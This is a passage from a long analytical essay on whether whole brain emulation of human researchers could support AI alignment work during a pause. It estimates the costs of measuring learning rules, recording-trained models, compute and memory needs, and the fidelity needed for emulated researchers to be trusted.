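Fixing a cell kills it, so each measurement captures only one moment. To see how a change develops over a day, researchers would have to give many similar neurons the same stimulus and fix them at different times.

Each measurement might cost $30 to $100 in materials and microscope time. The estimates below assume that each measurement takes half an hour of microscope time and that the campaign lasts about a year.

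| Measurements | Microscopes | Rough total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | $100 million |
| 10 million | 600 | $500 million to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5 billion to $10 billion |

A ten-year pause would leave enough time to grow neurons. Even if each batch took three months to mature, researchers could grow dozens in sequence, using the results of each to plan the next. The main unknown is how many measurements would be enough.

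The number of measurements needed could vary greatly. Suppose there are 300 types of neuron, and researchers test each with 10 input patterns, in 10 chemical environments and at 10 points in time. That makes 300,000 combinations, or about a million measurements if they repeat each one three times. If the result also depends on 10 possible histories of the synapse and 10 patterns of activity in its neighbours, they would need about 100 million. Researchers could skip most of the combinations if the rules turned out to be simple, but they would first have to discover that they were.

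Cultured neurons may also follow different learning rules from those in an adult brain. Researchers could set calcium to a realistic level and add dopamine, but the cells would still be only a few months old. Inglebert and Debanne cite several studies suggesting that some forms of synaptic weakening become harder to produce with age. A sensible programme would therefore test its rules against synapses in living animals before spending billions of dollars on more measurements.

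### Simulating the molecules instead

Another option is to simulate the chemistry inside a synapse and work out the rules from that. Researchers could then follow every molecule throughout the process instead of seeing only the result at one moment. They could also repeat the simulation with a single protein changed.

Simulating the molecules behind long-term change in a dendritic spine is currently very expensive. In 2025, Bartol and colleagues simulated about 1,000 molecules inside one spine, and ten seconds of activity took roughly 2,400 hours on a single processor core. Long-term change takes minutes or hours and involves many more molecules. With software adapted to graphics processors, a simulation of it might cost between $20,000 and $2 million.

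Each simulation run would provide more information than an experiment, perhaps enough to replace 10 to 100 of them. But even at the lowest price per run, and with 100 experiments replaced, the simulation would cost $200 per experiment replaced, compared with $30 to $100 for doing the experiment. It would also need accurate figures for how quickly the molecules react and move, which someone would have to measure or calculate.

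Better algorithms could change the comparison, since they would reduce the computing that simulations need without making neurons mature faster. For now, simulation is probably best used to fill gaps between experiments and help choose the next ones.

### Is fast signalling enough?

Some people think fast electrical signalling carries most of what matters. Dalrymple's argument from human reaction times supports this for quick thoughts, and people can often still think and speak after losing substantial brain tissue. A researcher's knowledge is presumably stored in their brain, so a model that reproduced the fast signals accurately might use that knowledge without copying the slow processes that created it. On this view, even a frozen emulation would keep much of what made the person worth emulating.

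The opposing view is that real thinking requires slow changes in the brain. Working on a difficult problem alters a researcher's brain, and each day's ideas depend partly on those alterations. Software developers can train an artificial network and then stop changing it, but a brain has no separate training phase. An emulation with the wrong slow processes might seem human for half a minute and then gradually stop behaving like one. Drugs and genetic differences that affect these processes can also change people's personalities, so errors in emulating them might affect more than memory.

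The first view is plausible for short answers, but the second is much more convincing for research. Someone who forgot every insight within minutes could still be clever, but could hardly develop a new theory. The simplest emulation worth building for alignment research would probably need learning rules that kept working for at least several days, even if it left out the growth of new synapses.

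Researchers could start testing such rules cheaply in flies. They could train living flies to avoid an odour, give a model with real fly wiring the same training, and compare the flies' choices with the model's a day later. If the model did not predict what the flies remembered, there would be little reason to trust similar rules in an emulated person.

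## Could a model trained on brain recordings replace a full map?

A model trained on brain recordings would probably be cheaper and quicker to build than an emulation based on a full map, but it seems unlikely to replace one for research. The best of these models predict how part of a mouse's brain responds to a film, or what a person's brain scan will show when they watch one. Nobody has built one that predicts what a person will think of next. A person's speech and brain scans also seem to contain far too little information to determine how their brain works.

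To build such a model, researchers skip most of the work described so far and fit a neural network to brain recordings. Weiler, in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, compares this to the method behind ChatGPT, with brain activity in place of text. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that people are an attractive model for safe AI because they cope well with unfamiliar situations and explore the world safely.

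### "Lo-fi" and "scanless" proposals

Foresight Institute has promoted this approach as "lo-fi" emulation. At its 2023 workshop, one group proposed to upload a mouse by recording video and sound throughout its life. Software would then search for an artificial network that behaved like the mouse. The group would compare the network with the living mouse on new tasks, and finally scan the mouse's connectome to check that the two worked alike. The group estimated the cost at about $10 million. The connectome comparison would be hard to interpret, because the units of a trained network need not correspond to neurons.

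*Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes several later versions of this idea. Catalin Mitelut of New York University planned to record electrical activity and behaviour in freely moving rodents, then train a model like a language model to predict both. Aurelia Song of the company Nectome suggested training a video model on human brain scans, and perhaps combining it with a model based on the brain's wiring. Patrick Mineault thought there might already be nearly enough neural data to train a large model. Mineault estimated that a million hours of recordings would be equivalent to about a trillion tokens, the word fragments language models learn from.

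The online essay *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes emulating a brain without scanning one. Its author would simulate proteins, use the results to train less compute-intensive models of the parts of a cell, and work up to whole cells. A simulated embryo would then grow into a brain. The data would come from chemistry, the human genome (about 750 megabytes), and experiments on cells, embryos and small animals. The author claims no expertise and expects the idea to work only if a pause on superintelligence lasts a long time.

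Even a long pause might not be enough. The method would produce a generic newborn, who would have to grow up and study before doing any research. If the simulation ran in real time and worked on the first day of a ten-year pause, the simulated child would be about ten years old when the pause ended.

Participants in the 2024 workshop made rough estimates for the lo-fi route:

| Animal | Cost | Time |
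|---|---|---|
| Mouse | At least $20 million | 4 years |
| Macaque monkey | $100 million | 5–6 years |
| Human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |

One working group at the same event thought a comprehensive human model might take 20 years. Workshop participants expected a mapped human emulation to cost only $2–4 billion, compared with Schons's estimate of $100 billion for the map alone, so the participants' other figures may be optimistic too. They named as risks a lack of data and the difficulty of covering every situation the model would have to handle correctly.

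### Predicting a mouse's visual cortex

The best evidence for models trained on brain recordings comes from vision. Andreas Tolias and colleagues built a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, the region that processes what the animal sees (Stanford Medicine, 2025). They recorded neurons in mice watching film clips, then trained a network to predict the neurons' activity from the clips. According to Stanford Medicine, the twin could then predict how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new videos and images.

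The team also used the twin to study wiring. The MICrONS consortium had recorded neurons in its cubic millimetre of mouse cortex before mapping them, so researchers could compare each neuron's responses with its connections. Neurons were more likely to connect with others that respond to the same kind of stimulus than with those that respond to the same part of the visual field. This is encouraging because a model trained only on activity helped reveal a rule about connections. But the rule describes an average tendency, so a modeller could not use it to work out which particular neurons are connected.

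The mouse twin predicts the brain's response to a video from the video itself, so it needs constant new input. It does not forecast the brain's own future activity, which is harder. The fish models in ZAPBench often failed to beat a simple average when predicting activity 30 seconds ahead. A researcher thinking about a proof with closed eyes would give a model like the mouse twin almost no input.

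Two models can also make equally good predictions for different reasons. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used the models to design images that should make neurons fire at chosen levels, then showed the images to monkeys while recording their neural activity. The test revealed differences between the models. It is demanding because the designed images can be quite unlike those a model learned from.

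Models of vision may do well partly because the visible world limits how any system can learn to see. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, discusses the hypothesis that networks trained on large, varied datasets come to represent the world in similar ways, and that the brain may too. Mineault thinks such convergence is the default but describes four gaps between the networks and visual cortex. Even if the hypothesis is roughly right, it helps much less with modeling a researcher's memories and hunches, which depend on that person's experiences.

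### Predicting human brain scans

Researchers cannot record single neurons across a whole human brain, so models trained on human data predict brain scans instead. Most use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. These changes lag several seconds behind the neural activity that causes them.

In March 2026 Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* presented a model that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and language. An automated news summary, *A New Digital Twin for Brain Activity Aims to Speed Research*, reports that Meta trained the model on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people and it did much better than older linear models. That averages about an hour and a half per person, so most of what the model learned must be common to many people.

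Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, introduced a model that can predict a scan from an image, fill in missing parts of a scan, and simulate how other regions respond when activity in one region changes. The last ability comes closest to emulation. Adeli tested it by comparing the simulated responses with the way regions vary together when people see the same image several times. The two matched, and more closely than with a simple linear model. But nobody had altered the activity of any region in those people, so this test cannot show that a real brain would respond as the model did.

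The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the Stanford Digital Brain Project aims to collect a much larger dataset, with about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. That is about 140 hours per person, a hundred times the average for TRIBE v2. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary Stevens, are funding the project with help from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

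The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned rounds of experiments, each covering more of what the mind does. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Researchers will record their brain activity in a powerful fMRI scanner, which shows detail down to about a millimetre, and separately with wearable magnetic sensors, which track activity by the millisecond. They will test the model on conditions left out of its training and on other groups' data.

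In its boldest idea, "super-resolution", the team proposes that a model trained to match both kinds of recording, as well as behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either recording shows, perhaps rivalling electrodes inside the brain. Researchers could check this in patients who already have electrodes for medical reasons. If it worked, brain-trained models would look much more promising. Until it is shown to work, the extra detail may come from the model's assumptions, because many patterns of fine activity would produce the same scan.

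According to The Transmitter, it is still unclear whether the project is feasible and how useful it will be to science. A review described in University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* found that the fidelity of a digital twin depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure, as well as on computing power.

Neuroscientists also disagree about what accurate predictions prove. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach, and that Meta, Stanford and Neuralink released or began building such models in 2026. It describes a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, whose group built the "digital sphinx", about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body. Serre and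 Pavlick (2025) asked a similar question in *From Prediction to Understanding*.

A model's correct predictions might be enough for a doctor choosing a treatment, but someone relying on an emulated researcher would also have to care why they are correct, because the researcher would be working on problems for which no recordings exist.

### How much information do speech and scans contain?

A rough calculation shows how far a person's data fall short of their wiring. For each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 86 billion neurons it connects to, and perhaps 5 more to give its strength:

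170 trillion × 42 bits ≈ 7,100 trillion bits ≈ 0.9 petabytes

Adding each synapse's position and proteins would bring the total to a few petabytes.

Suppose a person speaks 16,000 words a day. Words are fairly predictable in context, so each might carry about 10 bits. A year of speech then comes to about 58 million bits, or 7 megabytes.

Scans produce far more data. A scanner that recorded one two-byte value for each of the brain's 1.2 million cubic millimetres every 1.5 seconds would produce about 5.8 gigabytes per hour.

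| Source | Data per year | Years needed to reach 0.9 petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a person says | 7 megabytes | 120 million |
| 140 hours of scans | 0.8 terabytes | 1,100 |
| Eight hours of scans every day | 17 terabytes | 54 |

The scan figures greatly overstate the amount of useful data, because neighbouring values and successive images largely repeat one another and some of the rest is noise. Each value averages over thousands of neurons and, judging by the mapped sample of human cortex, about 150 million synapses.

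Speech and scans therefore cannot reveal a person's wiring synapse by synapse. They might still be enough to build a model that thinks much like the person, because many of the petabytes in a full map may not matter. Two worms can differ in up to half of their connections and still show normal worm behavior. Human brains also share a general plan, which must be much simpler than a full map because the genome that guides a brain's growth holds less than a millionth as much information as the finished wiring.

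The amount a researcher has learned may also be fairly small. If someone retained two bits for every waking second over 40 years, the total would be about 210 megabytes, roughly the information in 30 years of their speech. Even a year of scans would contain more data than that, but most of it would be unrelated to what the person had learned. No analysis could recover knowledge that left no trace in the recordings. A project could capture more of this knowledge by choosing its tasks carefully, for example by scanning mathematicians while they work through hard problems aloud.

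### Does training add parts that are not human?

When the data leave a gap, training fills it with whatever reduces the model's error. Suppose a team knows how a region's neurons fire but not how their synapses change over a day. It could borrow a learning rule from AI and adjust it until the model did as well as a person on memory tests. The model would become more capable, but it would learn differently from the person, and after a month of research it might hold views the person would never have reached.

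This is a serious objection because competence is much easier to measure than resemblance to a human. Software can check in seconds whether a model solved a problem, but not whether it solved it as a particular person would have. A team in a hurry would see its test scores rise with each trained part it added, and could easily take this as a sign that the emulation was getting more accurate. But each added part weakens the main reason for preferring an emulation to ordinary AI, which is that it would start with human values. According to Rao, the 2024 working group on mapped emulation considered its own route safer than the lo-fi one.

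Supporters of mapping reply that training is much more tightly constrained inside real wiring. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio argued at the same workshop that emulation reduces the number of free parameters, the values that training can choose. If the strength of every synapse were free, training would have to choose 170 trillion values. Suppose instead that the wiring is fixed, that there are 300 types of neuron, and that all the synapses from one type to another share five values:

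300 × 300 × 5 = 450,000 values

Recordings could plausibly determine that many. Training would also be unable to add new connections or send signals by a different route.

This constraint is not always enough. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly models had real wiring and shared values, yet models with almost the same error could work differently inside. The calculation also assumes that synapses between the same two cell types differ only in ways the map records. If a person's memories depend on the strengths of individual synapses, the builders would have to measure those strengths in the tissue, because training alone would produce strengths that need not match the person's.

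The reply is convincing for small gaps, such as how quickly a known type of neuron responds. It is much weaker for a missing learning rule, because the wiring map contains little information about how synapses change. Builders could reduce the danger by training the model only on recordings, never on how useful it is. They should also test the model on experiments left out of the training, such as silencing a brain region. Recordings used this way could help correct a mapped emulation, and Rao lists such correction among the possible benefits of lo-fi work.

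### Distilling a finished emulation

Training could also be useful after someone has built an emulation. In distillation, engineers run a large model, called the teacher, and train a smaller network to reproduce what it does. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* relies on a version of this at every level, replacing each detailed simulation with a trained model that needs less computation before moving up to the next. The aim of distilling a mapped emulation would be to reduce the computation needed to run it. All of the mapping would still be necessary, because the teacher has to exist first.

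An emulation would be an excellent source of training data because its operators could record everything. At 200 samples per neuron per second, they would get about 20 million times as many values as the scanner in the calculation above provides. They could also restart the emulation from the same state and ask it a different question, or silence a region and see what changed.

The student would still be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense unless it reproduced the teacher's internal rules. It could match the teacher on every task used in training and still fail on a new one, which is a serious weakness in a researcher. The teacher's ability to learn would be especially hard to distil. To train the student on how a month of work changes the teacher, engineers would have to run the teacher through many simulated months on different problems.

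However, the engineers could keep the full emulation as the teacher and use it to check the students. They might give routine work to many students, which need less computing power, then have the full emulation repeat a random sample of the tasks, along with any that gave surprising results. If the two often disagreed on one kind of problem, the engineers would know not to rely on the students for it.

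## How much computing would an emulated person need?

A human emulation that could learn would probably need between 10,000 and 60,000 of today's AI chips, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. It would run at roughly human speed at best and cost about $40,000 an hour, 200 times as much as employing a skilled person. Supercomputers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but the wiring was guessed and the networks could not learn.

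### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two scenarios for running a human brain, both without long-term learning. One uses point neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments and includes short-term synaptic change. In both, the computer advances the brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per second.

A point neuron needs at most about 40,000 arithmetic operations per second, and a five-compartment neuron about 3.45 million:

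86 billion × 40,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

Synapses outnumber neurons by about 2,000 to one, so they cost far more. In the five-compartment version, updating a synapse takes about 8 operations per step:

170 trillion × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Schons estimates that a model with point neurons, the simplest kind, would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second, or roughly 6 per synapse per step. The more detailed neurons take nearly 100 times as much computation as point neurons, but using them raises the total by less than half.

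Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind a brain model needs. Its advertised speeds are much higher, but they apply to multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is common in AI models and rare in brain models. At 67 trillion operations per second, the simple version needs about 150,000 chips and the detailed one about 209,000. Schons suggests 20,000 for the simple version, but each chip would have to do 500 trillion operations per second, so his figure requires either faster chips or a way to avoid most of the calculations.

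### Why memory runs out first

Each synapse in the detailed version takes up about 16 bytes, which record where it leads, how strong it is and what has happened to it in the last second or so. That comes to 2.7 petabytes in total. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 34,000 chips could hold the whole brain.

The chips also have to read those numbers from memory. Reading every synapse at every step means moving 27 exabytes per second, and an H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second, so the job would take 9 million chips. That is more than 40 times as many as the arithmetic requires, and most of the processors would be idle nearly all the time.

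Most synapses receive no spike in most steps, because a typical neuron fires only a few times per second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one go how far the synapse has recovered since the last spike. Each update takes about 100 operations. If neurons fire once per second on average, simulating the synapses takes only 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the neurons then require more computing than the synapses.

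| What the chips must do, with five-compartment neurons | H100s needed if every synapse updates at every step | H100s needed if synapses update only when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 5,000 |
| Moving data in and out of memory | 9 million | 12,000–36,000 |
| Holding the synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |

The second row assumes that the chips reach only 10 to 30 percent of their top memory speed, because spikes arrive at scattered synapses. The number of chips also depends on how often neurons fire. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.5 to 4 spikes per second as typical for resting human neurons in the cortex and hippocampus. At 4 per second across the whole brain, moving data would need 48,000 to 145,000 chips and become the main limit again. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that tracking so many separate events could cancel some of the savings.

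Some researchers think a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 instead of five, the neurons alone would need about 450,000 chips, assuming the computing required grows in proportion to the number of compartments.

Waiting for better chips helps less than one might expect, because chips are getting faster at arithmetic more quickly than at moving data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the arithmetic speed of leading hardware has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, ten years would bring about 240 times the arithmetic speed, but only 10 times the memory speed and 5 times the link speed. Chips designed to imitate neurons have a similar imbalance. Intel's Hala Point system holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, so matching a human brain would take 75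 systems for the neurons but more than 1,300 for the synapses.

### Is 10,000 to 40,000 chips right?

One published estimate puts a human emulation that can learn at 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips. Learning adds to the memory, because each synapse needs extra numbers, such as its recent calcium level and whether it carries a tag for lasting change. The estimate allows 3 to 5 petabytes in total, but its own inputs give a higher answer:

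3 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips

5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

The lower part of the published range assumes that the builders delete the weakest 50 to 90 percent of synapses, which cuts the computer memory needed to between 1 and 2 petabytes. Nobody has tested deleting synapses this way on a detailed brain model. It looks especially risky when copying a particular person, since some of that person's memories may depend on weak synapses.

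Some newer chips have 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so 10,400 to 17,400 of them could hold 3 to 5 petabytes without any deletion. The published range is therefore reasonable for the newest chips, but too low for H100s unless deletion works. Neither calculation includes memory for spikes in transit or a simulated body.

### The largest simulations so far

The best-known human-scale simulation is Fudan University's. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses running on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired 7 times per second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The often-quoted figure of 1/120 of real time is the slowest case. However, the model needed less computing because it used one-millisecond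 time steps, ten times as long as those in the estimates above.

The team had no wiring map, so they scanned one author's head with MRI, divided the brain into blocks about 3 millimetres across, and estimated how likely neurons in one block were to connect with those in another. The computer then used those likelihoods to choose individual connections at random. The scans could not show which way signals travel along a fibre. The model also left out learning and the time spikes take to travel.

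They then adjusted the strength of the synapses until the simulated brain scans resembled the author's real ones. At rest, the simulated and real scans had an average correlation of 0.93, partly because the model had been adjusted to match. In a test where the author rated pictures, the average fell to 0.53. For this test, the team worked out from the author's scans what input the visual area must have received, and fed that into the model instead of the pictures.

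Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, attribute the slow speed to memory and communication rather than arithmetic. The uneven distribution of connections in real brains makes this worse. Some blocks had 35 times as many outgoing connections as others, so processors with less work had to wait for busier ones.

In a larger run in September 2026, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The network needed the memory of at least 4,608 nodes, about 2.7 petabytes in total. That is the same as the estimate above for a human brain without learning, although this network had fewer synapses.

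The full run sustained 24 million billion operations per second, only about 1 percent of the processors' peak, partly because spikes make very small messages. The average message was 357 bytes, while the links between nodes work best with packets of several thousand bytes. The model's wiring again came from MRI, and its synapses were fixed. Feng and colleagues say biologists do not yet know enough about plasticity to include it reliably for a whole brain.

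CerebroSim can also save memory by regenerating random connections from a short formula each time a neuron fires, instead of storing them. An emulation could not do this, because a real person's connections do not come from a formula. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that the Fudan simulation also did not store information about individual synapses.

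Their own software does store it, but the largest network they ran had 230 million neurons on 1,024 processors. They calculated that JUPITER, a new European supercomputer, could hold about 20 billion neurons, roughly as many as the human cortex. This was an extrapolation, though Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports it as a demonstrated result.

The most detailed large simulation is of a mouse's cortex. Kuriyama and colleagues simulated 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, according to Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute. According to Feng and colleagues, the simulation used 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. CerebroSim used simpler neurons and simulated 4.7 million of them on each node.

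These runs are good evidence that existing machines can hold and update a network the size of a human brain, but they provide almost no evidence about whether such a network would think. None of the human-scale networks contains a real person's connections, so none could contain a person's memories or skills. Running a network built from a map of a real brain would take about as much computing, plus extra storage to record every connection exactly.

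### Could an emulation think faster than a person?

At human speed, a computer simulating a brain in 0.1-millisecond steps has 100 microseconds to complete each step. At five times human speed, it has 20 microseconds per step for all computing and communication.

If 20,000 H100s share the brain, each handles 4.3 million neurons. Updating those neurons, with five compartments each, takes about 11 microseconds if the chips use 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but double their speed. That leaves 9 of the 20 microseconds available for handling spikes. A message between two of LineShine's nodes takes at least 1.07 microseconds, so there is time for only a few exchanges. At ten times human speed, only 10 microseconds would be available, which is too short even to update the neurons.

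More chips would reduce the number of neurons on each, but they would not make messages travel faster. At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, which is shorter than the time a single message takes.

Delays in real brains relax this limit somewhat. A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, so the computer can often send it several steps before it is due at the receiving neuron. In CerebroSim, spikes had an average of 76 steps to reach neurons handled by other processes, though some had only one. Builders could put closely connected neurons on the same chip and use the network for slower connections.

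Even so, present models run far slower than the hoped-for five times human speed. Golosio and colleagues simulated part of a monkey's visual cortex with 4 million point neurons on 32 processors, and needed about 15 seconds to simulate each second of brain activity. Their processors were several years old, but the human brain has 20,000 times as many neurons as their model.

### How many could run at once?

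Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that the largest operating centre, Colossus 2, has 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. If every chip had 288 gigabytes of memory and used about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, the site could power about 470,000 chips, enough for 27 to 45 emulations.

AI 2027 projected that the world would have AI chips equal to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 80 gigabytes per H100, they would have 3,200 petabytes of fast memory, enough for 640 to 1,070 emulations. One percent of the chips could run 6 to 11. These estimates are approximate because forecasters count "H100-equivalents" by arithmetic speed, and an emulation depends more on memory.

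The stock of AI chips should be much larger by the time anyone has an emulation to run. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Legal limits on computing during a pause could slow or stop that growth, but even today's stock could support a small research institute of emulated people.

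### Why not just hire more people?

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so renting 20,000 of them costs about $40,000 an hour. A skilled person costs about $200 an hour. If the emulation ran five times as fast as a person on those 20,000 chips, each hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, still 40 times as much as the person. Renting 62,500 chips would cost $125,000 an hour.

One emulation running at human speed would cost $80 million over a working year of 2,000 hours. The same money would pay 200 researchers $400,000 each. The emulation could cost more if it had to sleep to keep its memories, because the chips would also have to run while it slept.

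A pause could make the chips cheaper, since AI companies would no longer need them to train stronger models. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the main cost of using them would be electricity. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 20,000 chips would cost about $2,400 an hour. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, each hour of its thinking would cost about $480, not far above the cost of hiring a person.

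But the chips would probably have other uses. A pause would rule out stronger AI but presumably leave today's systems available to help human researchers. If a copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, the hardware for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. The builders might free some of that hardware by distilling the emulation into a smaller network, but they would then have to trust that network.

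The cost of making the first emulation matters even more. Schons estimates that mapping a human brain would cost $100 billion. That would pay for 250,000 researcher-years, or 25,000 people throughout a ten-year pause. The same sum would rent the chips to run emulations for 1,250 working years. A project that ran only a few copies for a few years would therefore spend far more on mapping the brain than on running the emulations.

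An ordinary researcher is not worth emulating at these prices. Emulation makes more sense for someone whose contribution money cannot buy elsewhere. If only five people in the world could make progress on a crucial problem, hiring 200 others might achieve little, while ten copies of one of the five could explore ten approaches at once. The copies would share the original's blind spots, though, so the tenth would probably add less than the first.

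Speed could also justify the cost when each idea depends on the one before, because adding people does not help much with that kind of work. With two years of a pause left, an emulation running at five times human speed could do ten years of thinking. Both arguments apply only if the emulation is a copy of a particular person, with their training and judgement intact.

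## How faithful must an emulated researcher be for its work to be trusted?

How faithful an emulated researcher must be depends on its job. A rough emulation could help check proofs, because software or people can verify its work. An emulation that decides whether an AI system is safe to release would need the original's values as well as their intelligence, and no existing test could show that it had both. Brain damage can change a person's moral judgement while leaving their intelligence largely intact, so an emulation might likewise do good research without sharing the original's values.

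### Ability, values and evidence

An emulated researcher would have to be able to do the research and to want what the original wanted, such as honest results and safe AI. Other people would also need good evidence of both, since even a perfect copy would be of little use to a government that couldn't tell it was perfect.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade some of these qualities separately, with different scales for the complexity of a model's behaviour, its personality, how it copes with unfamiliar situations, and how long it can learn, from seconds to years. A model could therefore score well on behaviour and badly on personality. They say the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations, and they leave the question of preserving personality out of their report.

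### What each task requires

Alignment work includes tasks that make very different demands. The memory times below are rough estimates.

| Task | How long memory must last | Judgement needed | How others could check the result | Crudest emulation that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one step of a proof | Minutes | Little | Software or a mathematician repeats the check | Frozen or brain-trained |
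| Running an experiment | Days to weeks | Some, to notice odd results and choose what to try next | Another team repeats it, at some cost | Learning |
| Judging a research direction | Months, on top of years of training | A lot | By waiting, often for years | Learning, copied from an experienced researcher |
| Deciding whether a system is safe to release | Weeks to months | A lot, including how much risk to accept | Hardly at all before release | Learning, copied from a trusted person whose values demonstrably survived |

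A brain-trained model might also run routine experiments. But judging a new research direction or a new AI system would take it well outside its training data, where nobody could say whether it would still reason as a person does.

Even an afternoon's work may depend on processes that most models leave out. Byrnes, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, describes how animals learn to avoid a new food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it. In one brain region, a new taste starts two chemical changes within about half an hour. One fades after roughly three hours and the other after roughly eight. Byrnes suspects that something similar makes an idea easier to use three hours after you last thought about it than a day after. An emulation without such processes might remember the morning's results but keep losing its train of thought.

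The difficulty of checking matters as much as memory. If an emulation got one proof step in five wrong, a reliable checker would catch the mistakes and the project would lose only time. Now suppose an emulation makes the wrong release decision one time in 100, and nobody can catch the mistakes. Over 50 decisions, the chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40 percent

Asking ten copies to vote would help much less than asking ten different people, because the copies would share the same flaws.

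The case for crude emulation is awkward because living mathematicians and ordinary software can already do the tasks that a crude emulation could do soonest, and for much less money. The kind of judgement that might justify an emulation's cost requires the most faithful copy.

### How much damage can thinking survive?

People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think well. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a man who lost nearly all of his right hemisphere to a stroke at 39. Three years later he returned to part-time work as a graphic designer. Six years after the stroke he spoke fluently and scored 26 out of 30 on a general test of thinking, though he had trouble recognising incomplete pictures.

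Social skills can also survive the removal or disconnection of one hemisphere. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, studied four adults who had undergone this surgery for epilepsy at ages from three months to 20 years. All four had largely intact general intelligence, and none was consistently impaired at understanding emotions and other people, although they reported some everyday difficulties, such as having few friends.

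These cases suggest that an emulation could lack many neurons and still reason. But the patients' brains had years to adapt, whereas a frozen emulation could not reorganise itself. In the man who had the stroke, the networks of the surviving hemisphere were more strongly linked to one another than in healthy people. Fisher and colleagues think this may reflect reorganisation, but they had no scan from before the stroke to confirm it.

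Some patients may also do well because they never relied on the lost tissue for the ability being tested. Chang, Turkeltaub and Seydell-Greenwald (2025), in *When a Large Left Hemisphere Stroke is All Right for Language*, describe a woman whose stroke at 42 damaged 432 cubic centimetres of her left hemisphere, more than a third of the volume of a typical brain. Most people depend on the left hemisphere for language, but her language was intact from the start. Scans showed that her right hemisphere handled it, and had probably done so before the stroke.

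Strokes are also a poor model of the errors a crude emulation would make. After a stroke, the surviving neurons still follow normal biological rules. A crude emulation might include every neuron but simplify how all of them work, so a drug that affects the whole brain would be a closer comparison.

### Small chemical changes

Drugs can change moral judgement within hours. In 2010 Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant, made healthy volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. By contrast, in 2013 Perkins and colleagues found that higher doses of lorazepam, a sedative that can also impair the formation of new memories, made volunteers more willing to endorse direct harm.

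Lack of sleep has a subtler effect. In 2007 Killgore and colleagues kept 26 people awake for 53 hours and found that they took longer to decide about emotional dilemmas, but not other kinds. Long-term drinking may also affect moral judgment. *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues, 2012) compared 20 alcohol-dependent patients with 20 healthy people. The patients more often approved of harming someone for the greater good, but the study cannot show whether alcohol caused the difference.

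Most of these effects are modest, and many people take antidepressants without becoming untrustworthy. A copy that differed from its original only as much as a person differs after one pill might be acceptable. But people choose a drug and its dose, and the effects usually wear off. An emulation's builders would not know in advance how large their errors were or which way they would shift its judgement, and the errors would be permanent unless someone found them.

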